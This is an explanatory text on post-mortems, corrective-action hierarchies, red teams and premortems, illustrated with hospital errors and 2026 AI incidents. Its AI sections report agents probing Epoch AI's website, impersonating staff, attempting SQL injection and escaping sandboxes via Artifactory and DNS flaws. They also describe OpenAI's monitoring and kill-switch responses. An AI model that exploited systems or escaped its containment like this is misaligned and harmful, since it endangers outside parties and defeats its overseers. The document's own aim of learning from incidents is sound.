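A team also has to decide how far to trace the causes. Peerally and colleagues warn that investigators often stop at a cause that suits everyone, and leave out causes that the organisation cannot fix. For example, confusing packaging might contribute to a lens error, and the hospital could not redesign it alone. The investigators should still record the cause and tell the manufacturer, which may be getting similar reports from other hospitals.

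### Writing and circulating the report

The software study collected post-mortem templates from across the industry. The most common elements were a summary, a basic timeline and a list of actions, and 91 percent of the people surveyed saw collecting fixes as the core purpose of a post-mortem. But a team with different equipment can do little with a list of fixes. It needs to know how the failure happened so that it can look for similar problems in its own systems. A good report therefore gives the evidence for each cause and lists what the investigators could not establish.

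The people involved should read a draft and correct factual errors. Awkward findings also tend to disappear at this stage. According to Peerally and colleagues, hospital reports do not always reflect what investigators discussed, partly because the authors have to keep working with the people they write about. If the team keeps the drafts and comments, an auditor can later see who removed what.

The final version should go to the staff who reported the problem, whoever must decide on the recommendations, and other teams that face the same hazard. A study followed twelve engineers at one company for three months and found that they used old reports to update their understanding of how the company worked. One incident showed that a customer support team in another state was handling many security problems and had no way to contact the security engineers. The company put the two groups in touch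 and later trained the support staff.

### Blameless review and accountability

In a *blameless* review, investigators do not look for a culprit, and the organisation does not punish people for honest mistakes. The main purpose is to get fuller accounts from people who would otherwise fear for their jobs. Blaming one person can also leave the hazard in place for the next person. The two wrong lenses, for example, involved different surgeons.

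Critics object that this removes accountability. A patient who was harmed may want somebody to answer for the harm, and a careless doctor or a manager who ignored warnings could escape responsibility by blaming "the system". Peerally and colleagues partly agree. They attribute the vast majority of errors to defective systems, but think it is clearly wrong to ignore accountability when an investigation finds neglect or a blatant breach of the rules. They also point out that "no blame" is often untrue, because employers, professional regulators and courts still punish people, as all three did in RaDonda Vaught's case.

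The usual reply is that learning and discipline are both necessary but should be separate. Investigators find out what happened, and a different body, with its own evidence and procedures, decides whether anyone deserves punishment. Investigators refer cases to that body only under rules that staff knew beforehand. Staff still have to give a full account of what they did, and managers remain responsible for fixing the hazard, so a blameless review can be more demanding than a reprimand.

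This is convincing for ordinary slips, but the separation is hard to maintain in a small company where the manager who runs the review also decides on promotions. It is also hard to decide which acts deserve blame. Many organisations now prefer the term "just culture", and some use flowcharts to decide whether an act was blameworthy. Peerally and colleagues think such tools can make conduct look simply acceptable or unacceptable when the circumstances were much more complicated. Whether staff believe the promise also depends on how the last person who admitted a mistake was treated.

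### Do debriefs improve performance?

The best quantitative evidence on reviews of this kind concerns *debriefs*, in which a team discusses something it has just done. The US Army calls them after-action reviews. At its training centre, a unit goes over what it meant to do, establishes what happened, explores why, considers what to learn, and looks ahead to the next day's mission.

Allen and colleagues claim that well-run debriefs improve team effectiveness by 25 percent, citing a 2013 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones). The meta-analysis covered 46 samples and found an average effect (*d*) of 0.67 standard deviations, which means that a typical team or person with a debrief did better than about 75 percent of those without one. The 25 percent seems to refer to this move from the 50th to the 75th percentile, rather than to 25 percent more output or fewer mistakes.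 Keiser and Arthur later pooled 61 studies and found an effect of about 0.79. The two analyses probably share some studies, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

These effects are large for a practice that takes so few resources. The 2013 analysis found similar results in simulated and real settings. It counted a meeting as a debrief only if participants took an active part, discussed specific events, drew on more than one source of information and aimed to learn, so its results do not apply to meetings in which people only blame each other.

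Most of the evidence, however, concerns how well people did at a task or in training. The measures in the 2013 analysis included simulator results, game scores, ratings by experts or by the participants themselves, and some hospital and personnel records. Generally, the same people who discussed a task then repeated it.

Preventing a repeat incident is different, because the next person to face the hazard may arrive a year later and never have heard of the review. Serious incidents are also rare, which makes improvement hard to detect. A hospital that averages one wrong-lens incident a year has about a 20 percent chance of seeing at most one over a three-year period, even if nothing has changed. The meta-analyses are therefore a good reason for teams to hold debriefs, but they do not show that post-mortems prevent repeat errors.

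Debriefs can also do harm. Allen and colleagues warn that a poor one may reinforce an inaccurate story and spread responsibility so widely that nobody acts. Their recommendations include training the leader, focusing on a few important issues, using objective data, and recording the conclusions so that someone can follow them up.

### Two post-mortems of one AI incident

In November 2026, two organisations published post-mortems of the same events on the same day. Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models for misalignment, had given agents an impossible task in October and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for benchmark answers that did not exist.

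*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) says that AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for hidden access points, impersonated Epoch staff by name and job title, and attempted an SQL injection, an attack that sends unauthorised commands to a database. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events and reports that nobody gained access to private data.

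Trajectory's first fix was to redirect the agents to a local copy of the website. The agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and went back to the real site twice. The redirection hadn't blocked access to the live site, and the agents' task was still impossible. The fix would have worked only if the agents had not noticed the copy, or had stayed on it anyway.

Neely writes that Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Asking why nobody else was watching is more useful than treating the manager's absence as the single root cause, because managers will go on leave again. Epoch used its account to propose minimum standards for the whole evaluation industry: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

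Two accounts are valuable because each organisation had evidence the other lacked. Trajectory knew what it had told the agents and who was supervising them, while Epoch could see what reached its website. Neely thinks each was also more candid because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, but both had reputational reasons to be open, and one pair of reports is not enough to tell how a less willing company would behave. Outsiders can also investigate from inside a company, as they did at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

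### How well AI models analyse incidents

AI models can read logs much faster than people can, so companies have a reason to use them in investigations. The evidence on how well the models find causes varies greatly with the data they can access.

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 incident reports from five cloud services, including Microsoft Azure and GitHub. The researchers removed sentences that revealed the cause, then gave models each incident's title and a short summary and asked for the cause and a remedy. They graded three models' answers by hand on 125 incidents. The models got the cause right in 26.4 percent of cases and the remedy in 25.9 percent. Only 7 of their 375 answers about causes matched the engineers' explanation precisely.

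In one case, customers could not attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a system that distributes traffic. The model's diagnosis was a failure in the upload function, probably in "the backend service, API, or database". This mostly restates the symptom, but it scored well on automatic measures that compare wording. People also restate the symptom when they write that a service failed because a server stopped responding.

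These results are weak evidence about the best current systems. The three models tested were GPT-4.1 and two smaller open models, all well behind the leading models of late 2026. They had only a summary and no logs, so they had to guess, as a human engineer would.

Models do much better when they can examine the data. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested several approaches on 90 cases. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, put the right cause first in 77.2 percent of them. Agents designed specifically for this work did so in between 15.6 and 53.3 percent. A simpler one-shot method reached 65.3 percent, which suggests that the special designs hindered the models. Codex was more accurate when the fault was in a service (81.4 percent) than when it was in a node, one of the machines on which services run (63.6 percent).

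The 26 and 77 percent figures come from different cases, models and scoring methods, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. The second test was also narrower. A team that finds the faulty component knows where to start repairs, but a post-mortem must also explain why someone made a risky change and why nobody caught it. A model can draft a timeline and suggest causes, provided it links each claim to a record a person can check. Server logs could have shown an agent's requests to Epoch's website, but an investigator would have had to ask someone at Trajectory to learn that a manager was on medical leave.

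## Turning findings into changes that last

A post-mortem usually produces a list of recommendations. Whether the error happens again depends on what kind of changes are on the list, and on whether anyone makes them and checks that they worked.

### The action hierarchy

Safety engineers rank corrective actions by how well they expect each to last. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the simplest form of this *action hierarchy*. The best action removes the hazard by changing the design. The next best puts a physical guard between people and the hazard. The weakest only warns people about the hazard.

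Hospitals often use a longer version from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces. It has three grades: strong, medium and weak. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) adapted it for a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, and the examples below come from its list.

| Grade | What the action does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Changes the building, equipment or process, so that safety depends less on anyone's memory | Interlocks, standard equipment, removing unnecessary steps |
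| Medium | Makes the right action easier, but people still have to take it | Checklists, software changes, more staff, simulation training with refreshers |
| Weak | Asks people to know more or take more care | Training sessions, warning labels, new policies, double checks |

An interlock stops a machine from running until the operator has done something, such as closing a door. In the simple version of the hierarchy it counts only as a guard, because the hazard is still there. The VA grades it as strong because it works whether or not the operator remembers the danger. A double check ranks lower than many people would expect, because the second person tends to trust the first, and one failed in the wrong-lens case.

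Weak actions wear off for several reasons. Training reaches only the staff who are there at the time. If a fifth of a ward's staff leave each year, about half of those trained will be gone after three years. Those who stay may not benefit much. Kellogg and colleagues point out that many errors in healthcare are slips, which happen when someone does a familiar task without thinking about it. That person already knows the rule, so teaching it again adds little. People also find it hard to keep paying full attention to a check that almost never finds anything, especially on a busy day.

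One case from the hospital that Kellogg and colleagues studied shows how a team can strengthen an action. Two patients on the same unit had the same surname, and the wrong one received a lung scan. The investigators recorded this response: "Staff were reminded of the correct procedure for identifying patients." A team could have rewritten it twice:

- Weak: remind staff to confirm each patient's identity before a scan.
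- Medium: have the records software flag any two patients on a unit who share a surname, and add a date-of-birth check to the scanning checklist.
- Strong: fit the scanner with an interlock, so that it will not start until the operator scans the patient's wristband and the number matches the order.

The medium version still needs someone to read the flag. The strong version would work even at three in the morning with a temporary technician who had never heard of the earlier mix-up. But it costs more, needs an override for emergencies, and does nothing if a nurse has put the wrong wristband on the patient. If wristbands often fail to scan, staff will start to use the override routinely, and the interlock will become little more than a warning.

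A weak action is sometimes the right one. If nobody on a ward knows how to use a new pump, they need training. A hospital can also send a warning on the day of an accident, while an interlock may take a year to buy and install. This becomes a problem when the warning is the only action the hospital takes.

### What hospital investigations recommend

*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) graded every recommendation from six years of investigations into the most serious incidents in Victoria, Australia. Kwok and colleagues did the same for two years of investigations in Hong Kong, where hospitals must also investigate some errors that could have caused serious harm but did not. Kellogg and colleagues sorted recommendations from one large teaching hospital in New York State by type.

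| | Victoria | Hong Kong | New York State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2010–2015 | October 2016–September 2018 | 2001–2008 |
| Setting | 36 public health services | 43 public hospitals and institutes | One hospital with 750 beds |
| Investigations | 227 | 214 | 302, of which 106 proposed changes |
| Recommendations | 1,137 | 760 | 499 or 731 |
| Strong | 8% | 2% | Not graded |
| Medium | 44% | 15% | Not graded |
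| Weak | 48% | 82% | Not graded |

Strong recommendations were rare in both places that graded them. Their share of all recommendations could be misleading, though, because a team that recommends one good redesign and nine reminders may have done all it needed to. The share of investigations that produced at least one strong recommendation is more useful. It was 28 percent in Victoria and at most about 8 percent in Hong Kong, where 214 investigations produced 18 strong recommendations.

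The gap between 48 and 82 percent of recommendations graded weak is harder to interpret. Training made up 61 percent of all recommendations in Hong Kong, perhaps because nearly two thirds of the incidents there were medication errors. Grading also involves judgement. One expert graded all the recommendations in Victoria. In Hong Kong, two reviewers worked independently, and their agreement scored 0.65 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

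The line between medium and weak actions is also debatable. Kwok and colleagues graded revising an existing policy as medium but issuing a new one as weak, although staff have to read and remember both. Revising policies was among the most common recommendations in Victoria. If Hibbert and colleagues graded it the same way, their 44 percent for medium actions probably includes many that a stricter reviewer would call weak.

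At the New York hospital, 196 of the 302 investigations proposed no change because the team had decided that the patient received proper care and no action was necessary. For the other 106, Kellogg and colleagues report 731 proposed solutions in their abstract but 499 in their results. Only the lower total fits their average of 4.7 per investigation. They report that the most common types were training (20 percent), changes to a process (19.6 percent) and re-emphasis of an existing policy (15.2 percent), but these percentages appear beside the higher total, so they are best read as approximate.

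The same hospital repeatedly left surgical objects, such as sponges, inside patients. It investigated each case, but the cases continued throughout the eight years. After one, the investigators wrote that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence" and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at two staff meetings. Kellogg and colleagues think such events recurred because the solutions were poor. That is plausible, but the hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, and even a much safer hospital of that size might have left a few objects behind. The researchers also did not compare it with a hospital that chose stronger actions.

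### Why teams choose weak actions

The choice of remedy often follows from the analysis. In Hong Kong, investigators attributed 46 percent of root causes to staff behaviour. The largest group, 30 percent of all causes, was "violations" of a policy or guideline. A violation is supposed to be deliberate, but Kwok and colleagues noticed many reports in which the staff had forgotten a step or been unaware of the situation. Once investigators name carelessness as the cause, retraining looks like the natural remedy.

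Even a better diagnosis did not always lead to an action that addressed the cause. In one case, a patient received the wrong dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic. The investigators blamed unclear speech between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist, but did not explain what had been unclear. They recommended telling staff about the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting, rather than changing how the three pass on a dose.

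Short deadlines and limited authority can also lead investigators to recommend training rather than redesign. Hong Kong's hospitals have eight weeks to submit a report, and the New York hospital had 30 to 60 days. An investigation team can arrange a training session in that time, usually without asking for money. A redesign may need a supplier, a budget and the consent of several departments. Kwok and colleagues attribute weak recommendations partly to the difficulty of making large improvements and partly to investigators' lack of training. The last centrally run training course for Hong Kong's hospitals had been in 2009.

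Hibbert and colleagues suggest that hospitals spend less time investigating similar incidents one by one and more time analysing them together. This could help hospitals understand the incidents and also get funding for changes. A proposal that cites ten cases of sponges left inside patients might persuade a finance director to buy new equipment where a single case might not.

### Do stronger actions prevent more errors?

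None of these three studies measured whether a given action worked. They graded recommendations on a scale based on the assumption that strong actions work better, so they cannot test that assumption. Kellogg and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no trial had examined how well root cause analysis or its proposed solutions prevent later events. Their team had earlier ranked types of solution by effectiveness, but based the ranking on the views of front-line staff and safety experts.

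The engineering argument for the hierarchy is nevertheless a good one, and the British experience with vincristine connectors fits it.

There is little direct evidence on outcomes. Percarpio and colleagues studied 139 US veterans' hospitals and found an association between the hospitals' use of root cause analysis and some measures of complications after surgery, according to *Experience feedback committees* (François, Lecoanet and colleagues, 2018). The study could not establish causation, since a well-staffed hospital might both investigate more and operate more safely. It also compared how hospitals used investigations, not how strong their corrective actions were. François and colleagues report that other studies of reporting systems and root cause analysis found either no effect or only anecdotal effects.

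A better test would have hospitals adopt one strong action against one hazard at different times, in random order. Researchers could then compare hospitals that had adopted it with those still waiting. Until someone does this for a range of hazards, the hierarchy is a reasonable guide to which action to try first, but each organisation has to check for itself whether the action worked.

### Following an action through

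Even a strong recommendation has no effect until someone carries it out. François and colleagues examined a year of paperwork from 20 safety committees at a French university hospital with 1,347 beds. The committees reviewed 1,707 reported events, analysed 91 in depth and decided on 206 corrective actions. They named a person responsible for 77 percent of the actions but set a deadline for only 26 percent. Their minutes recorded follow-up of earlier actions at 58 percent of meetings. Five committees had stopped work for 6 to 26 months, for reasons such as the departure of the leader.

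An organisation can avoid most of these gaps by settling five things before it accepts an action. For the scanner interlock, they might look like this:

| What to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| One owner | The head of imaging |
| A deadline | Interlocks working on all four scanners by 30 June |
| Money and time | A budget for the equipment, and two weeks of an engineer's time |
| A test of effect | The scanners block all 60 attempts with a mismatched test wristband, and staff use the override in fewer than 1 percent of scans over the next three months |
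| A rule for closing the action | The hospital's quality office closes it after seeing the test results |

Each action should have one owner, because two people can each assume that the other is dealing with it. The owner needs enough authority to make the change, which rules out the most junior member of the investigation team. If the action is assigned to a post as well as a person, it passes to the successor when the owner leaves.

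If managers refuse to fund a corrective action, the organisation should record who accepted the remaining risk and when. Leaving the action open for three years without a budget also amounts to accepting the risk, but nobody has to justify that decision.

The hospital has to choose the test before it makes the change, because almost any result can look like success afterwards. People can take a fall in reported mix-ups as a sign that the change worked, or a rise as a sign that staff are reporting better. The test should also measure something that happens often enough to count. Real mix-ups are too rare, but the hospital can try the interlock with a mismatched wristband as often as it likes.

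If a safeguard passes all *n* independent tests, a rough upper limit for its true failure rate, with 95 percent confidence, is 3 divided by *n*. The limit is therefore nearly 30 percent after ten straight passes and 5 percent after 60. It applies only to the kind of failure the testers checked for. The count of overrides covers cases where the interlock works but staff bypass it. A careful hospital would also check whether the new step delays urgent scans.

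Someone other than the owner should close the action, since the owner has an interest in being finished. The action's record should have two dates: when the owner made the change ("done"), and when the change passed its test ("worked"). Many tracking systems have a field only for the first. Managers who see that 95 percent of actions are complete may then conclude that the organisation is learning, even if most of those actions were just training sessions. Completion targets make this worse because they encourage weak actions, which are the easiest to complete.

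In one clear case, OpenAI completed a corrective action that did not work. In early July 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, its security staff found that AI agents had taken control of Artifactory, an internal service that supplied the agents with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff withdrew a shared credential from new work, blocked the flaws they knew about and restricted the requests that agents could make. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents got onto the internet again through a different flaw in the same service.

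The staff had closed the routes they knew about, but the hazard remained because the agents could still reach a service with its own internet connection. A test set in advance might have shown this. For example, skilled attackers could have spent several days trying to get out through the rebuilt service before the company resumed its evaluations.

### OpenAI's plan of action

On 26 August OpenAI published a longer plan with four parts: stronger isolation of research systems, more monitoring, better training of the models, and clearer rules for responding to incidents. It reported its progress on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The grades in the table are the author's judgement, based on the VA's scale. The last column draws on accounts of the November update in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) and, from Japan, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*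 (2026). Both accounts rely on OpenAI's own statements.

| Action planned in August | Grade | What OpenAI reported by November |
|---|---|---|
| Cut high-risk research off from the internet and run it in isolated virtual machines | Strong | Training takes place offline, behind three layers of isolation |
| Monitor the models' written reasoning and their actions | Medium | Monitoring covers all activity by the most capable research models |
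| Give staff the means to stop a run quickly | Medium, or strong where the stop is automatic | Work pauses automatically if a monitor detects a model on the internet |
| Train models to stay within limits and to stop when a task is impossible | Uncertain | Models must pass tests of their behaviour before staff can use them outside the research environment |
| Define which problems staff must escalate and who can halt a run | Weak | An internal safety group can review decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them |

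Isolation earns a strong grade because it works without researchers having to remember anything. It is still a guard, since the models inside may keep looking for a way out. On 20 September, an isolated agent got out by sending questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured part of the training system's DNS, the service that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. As in July, the way out was through a supporting service that nobody had thought of as an exit.

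Agents reached the internet on 8 July, but OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity that led it to them until 19 July. In September, its new monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes. This is good evidence that the monitoring can work, but one detected escape is not enough to tell how many others it would miss.

The response was slower. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) set a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. 日本時事新聞 reports that in September a person began checking three minutes after the alert, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. If the rule applied to that alert, the responders far exceeded the limit less than a month after OpenAI published it. The rule depends on someone having the nerve to halt expensive work on uncertain evidence,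 much as a reminder depends on a nurse's memory.

OpenAI has since made stopping a run depend less on individuals. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself goes down. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. But the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide. If deciding took up most of those two and a half hours, a faster switch would have saved little time, and the automatic pause is the more important change.

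Training the models is the hardest part of the plan to grade, because the hierarchy was designed for human workers. Training ranks low for people because they forget, get distracted and leave. A trained model does none of these in the same way, and a change to its behaviour applies to every copy, which makes training it more like redesigning a machine. But nobody can yet inspect a model and confirm that it will stay within a limit in a new situation, the way an engineer can inspect a connector and see that it does not fit. OpenAI wrote in November that it could not yet rely on this kind of training alone to prevent harm during research.

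The hierarchy also raises the question of whether OpenAI could have removed part of the hazard. The agents were working on a set of 898 hacking tasks, and before the incident none of the company's models had solved 198 of them. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI's main response is to train models to recognise a broken or impossible task and stop. It could also remove the tasks that have no solution, since they measure only how far an agent will go, or give agents an approved way to abandon them. It does have a reason to keep some tasks that no model has solved yet, because they show when a new model can do something that earlier ones could not.

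The August plan had gaps as a record of corrective actions. OpenAI listed much of it under "Changes made" but described many of the items as still in development. It published no named owners, deadlines or budgets, though it may keep these internally. The November update filled some of the gaps by reporting what was in operation. OpenAI now has teams of its own models continually trying to break out of the isolated environments.

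## Red teams and organised dissent

A red team can attack a system, as when OpenAI has models try to break out of its isolated environments. It can also attack a plan or a belief, but the evidence this produces is harder to judge.

If an attack on a system succeeds, an engineer can repeat it to confirm the fault, and again later to check the repair. A red team's objection to a plan can't be tested this way. For example, a red team might warn that a hospital's new drug-ordering software will cause mix-ups because night staff will share logins. Managers can reasonably disagree, and nobody will know who was right until the wards start using the software. The red team should therefore write down what it expects to happen and by when, so that someone can check the warning later.

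In both cases, failure to find a fault is weak evidence that none exists, because it shows only that these attackers found nothing with the time and access they had.

### Setting up a red team

A red team needs a specific question, such as "Can a nurse give a patient somebody else's drug without the software stopping it?" Managers can act on the answer. A broad question like "Is the software safe?" invites a long list of minor complaints. The team also needs limits on what it may touch, and somebody who can halt the exercise at any hour. In 2026, tests by Trajectory Labs and by the UK's AI Security Institute reached outsiders who had not agreed to take part.

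How much access a red team should have depends on what the organisation wants to learn. A team that starts with no inside knowledge shows what an outsider could do, but it may spend most of its time learning things that staff could have explained in an hour. A team with passwords, design documents and an engineer to question will usually find more faults per day. If the team is reviewing a plan, it should see the evidence the planners used and the options they rejected, because otherwise the planners can dismiss its criticism as uninformed.

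The team should report to someone who can order a change and whose reputation doesn't depend on the plan. For the hospital's software, that might be the medical director or a board committee. If the team reports to the project manager, the project manager decides which findings others hear about, and may also write the team members' appraisals.

It is usually worth bringing in a red team twice, first when there is a draft design but no signed contract, and again when there is a working version. Before there is a design, the team has nothing to attack. If it first arrives a week before launch, its findings can only delay the project or embarrass the people running it, so managers have a strong incentive to play them down.

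Each finding then needs a written answer from a named manager by a set date. The manager can agree to fix the fault, accept the risk and give a reason, or dispute the finding with evidence. The red team should see the answer and retest anything the manager reports as fixed.

The members can be permanent staff, staff on loan from other jobs, or outsiders.

| | Standing internal team | Temporary internal team | Outsiders |
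|---|---|---|---|
| Main strength | Knows the organisation and remembers old faults | Brings in people who do the work, at low cost | Don't depend on the organisation's managers for promotion |
| Main weakness | Comes to share its colleagues' assumptions | Members go back to working for the people they criticised | Need time to learn the system, and may want the next contract |
| After the exercise | Can chase unanswered findings and retest repairs | Disbands, so someone else must chase them | Usually leave once they have delivered a report |
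| Best suited to | Systems that change every week | One large decision | High stakes, or a dispute that insiders can't settle |

A small company rarely needs a standing red team, but it needs one person to keep the list of findings after the other reviewers have moved on.

### Red teams at AI companies

AI companies use their own red teams and outside testers, including government ones. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described tests by the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of the systems the agent could reach. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

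Anthropic gave the government testers early versions of its safeguards, along with some unprotected models. One weakness they found led the company to redesign part of its safeguards rather than just block that attack. A redesign is the stronger response in the action hierarchy. Both accounts come from the companies, which have more reason to publicise a finding they have fixed than one they haven't. But in both cases the company that received the findings could also make the repairs.

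Reporting lines are harder to see from outside. Fortune reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team sat in the company's policy division. That puts some distance between the team and the staff who build and sell the models, which should make it easier for the team to be candid, but a policy executive can't normally order an engineer to fix something. The team has since turned to flaws in other people's software, where Anthropic has no authority over the repairs.

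### When findings outrun fixes

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself and reports the flaws it finds to their maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic can suggest a repair, but the maintainers decide whether to make and release it.

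Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, described a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws Glasswing found. By early November, Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed and had reported 4,866 more to maintainers. On those figures, about 4 percent of the reported flaws had a fix. The review, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), adds that a bug in the ledger seems to inflate the number of reported flaws, which would make the true share somewhat higher.

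On its own dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives a larger number of repairs and shows where the rest of the findings are.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received after that review | 1,862 |
| Maintainers received directly from Anthropic, without it | 3,225 |
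| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 629 |

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, explains that the 217 are part of the 629. The larger figure covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, and raises the share to 12 percent of the 5,087 reports. That share doesn't measure how many users are safe, because many people install updates late or never.

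Part of the gap exists because the ledger grew from 2,736 entries in early September to 7,349 in early November, so many maintainers had been given little time to respond. But Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some serious flaws were still unpublished after its 90-day deadline.

Review and reporting were also bottlenecks, so a model that found flaws twice as fast would mostly have added to the backlog. Outside firms had reviewed only 17 percent of the possible flaws, and fewer than a third of the ones they confirmed had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic says it held back many more because it lacked the capacity to report them. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) had described the same shortage of human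 reviewers a month earlier.

Poor reports also use up maintainers' time. VulnCheck looked at 34 reports that the project behind the widely used program curl had published. The maintainers had rejected 19 as not security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic's outside firms confirmed a much higher share of findings, 94.2 percent, but that rate covers only the findings they reviewed and includes real bugs that were duplicates or that the maintainers didn't intend to fix. Claude also tends to overrate severity. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

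KIberblick runs a much smaller search and checks every finding before reporting it. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. The comparison isn't a fair test, since KIberblick chose a more manageable number of flaws and is describing its own service. VulnCheck also has an interest, because it sells data on software flaws. Still, a red team that sends fewer, better-checked findings will probably get a larger share of them fixed when the people making the repairs are short of time.

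For reports it sends from January 2027, Anthropic will cut its deadline for fixing a flaw before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. It argues that another model is now likely to find the same flaw within 90 days. The threat of publication gives a red team some power over people it can't instruct, but it doesn't give volunteers more time to make the fixes. Anthropic also says it will agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large batch of reports, and will include a suggested patch where it can.

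When Anthropic logs a flaw in the ledger, it publishes a *hash*, a code calculated from the text of the report. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw. When the company later publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has altered the text. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash, so it can't drop a finding unnoticed. This practice would be useful to any organisation that wants outsiders to trust its records.

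### The premortem

Most plans don't justify a full red team. A cheaper option is the *premortem*, in which the people working on a plan assume that it has failed and explain why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, contrasts it with an ordinary critique, where team members discuss what might go wrong. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The leader explains the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed badly. McDermott (2023), who writes about the method as MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, uses it, suggests a crystal ball that shows the failure but not its cause.
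3. Everyone spends two minutes alone, writing down reasons. "We ran out of money" is too vague. "The supplier raised its price after we had trained the staff" is specific enough to act on.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason at a time until the lists run out.
5. The manager uses the combined list to change the plan.

McDermott says this can take less than half an hour. People write alone so that the first speaker doesn't set the topic for everyone, and the instruction to explain a failure makes criticism part of the job. In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for air campaign planners. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then said that the software would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

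Written records can make people less frank. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that the results of a premortem in government may leak, or that participants may use it to water down a strategy. They held their own premortems quietly, in a trusted group, without written records. That protects the participants, but nobody can later check whether the premortem changed anything. A reasonable compromise is to record each change to the plan and who is responsible for it, but not who raised the problem.

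The best-known evidence for premortems is weaker than people often claim. Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30 percent, citing experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that the researchers counted reasons and did not assess their quality. People who treated an event as certain gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who treated it as possible.

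In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested how different ways of critiquing a plan affect people's confidence in it. They gave 178 university students a plan for handling an H1N1 flu outbreak and assigned them to five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. After the students suggested improvements, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group. The experiment didn't measure whether the plan would have worked, and the drop in confidence was an improvement only if the students had been too confident to begin with.

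Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar effect with 53 students and a plan for making university staff and students change their passwords. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups and individuals lost about the same amount of confidence, though a sample that small could easily miss a modest difference.

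An experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff comes closer to showing that premortems find real problems. As Collins describes it, they put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Judges who didn't know which method a team had used scored the premortem teams higher for creative, plausible risks and for useful changes to the plan. The exercise was based on a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at spotting serious problems that its original planners had missed. That comparison tests a form of accuracy, but on only one project.

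There is also some evidence that premortems improve performance. In field exercises with 52 US Army cadets, teams that used a premortem committed fewer fouls than teams that used the standard military review, and took no longer to plan. It is less clear whether people need to imagine that the plan has already failed. In one experiment with 72 people, the premortem produced about as many reasons as asking for a worst-case scenario. In another, with 82 people, the premortem produced more.

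### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A *devil's advocate* is someone whose job is to argue against the preferred option, whatever they privately think. For the hospital's software, the steps might be:

1. Before the meeting, the medical director assigns the role to somebody senior enough to be heard, and tells everyone.
2. The advocate gets the plan, the evidence behind it and a few days to prepare.
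3. The advocate lists the plan's main assumptions and makes the best case against each.
4. The planners answer, and the advocate says which answers are inadequate.
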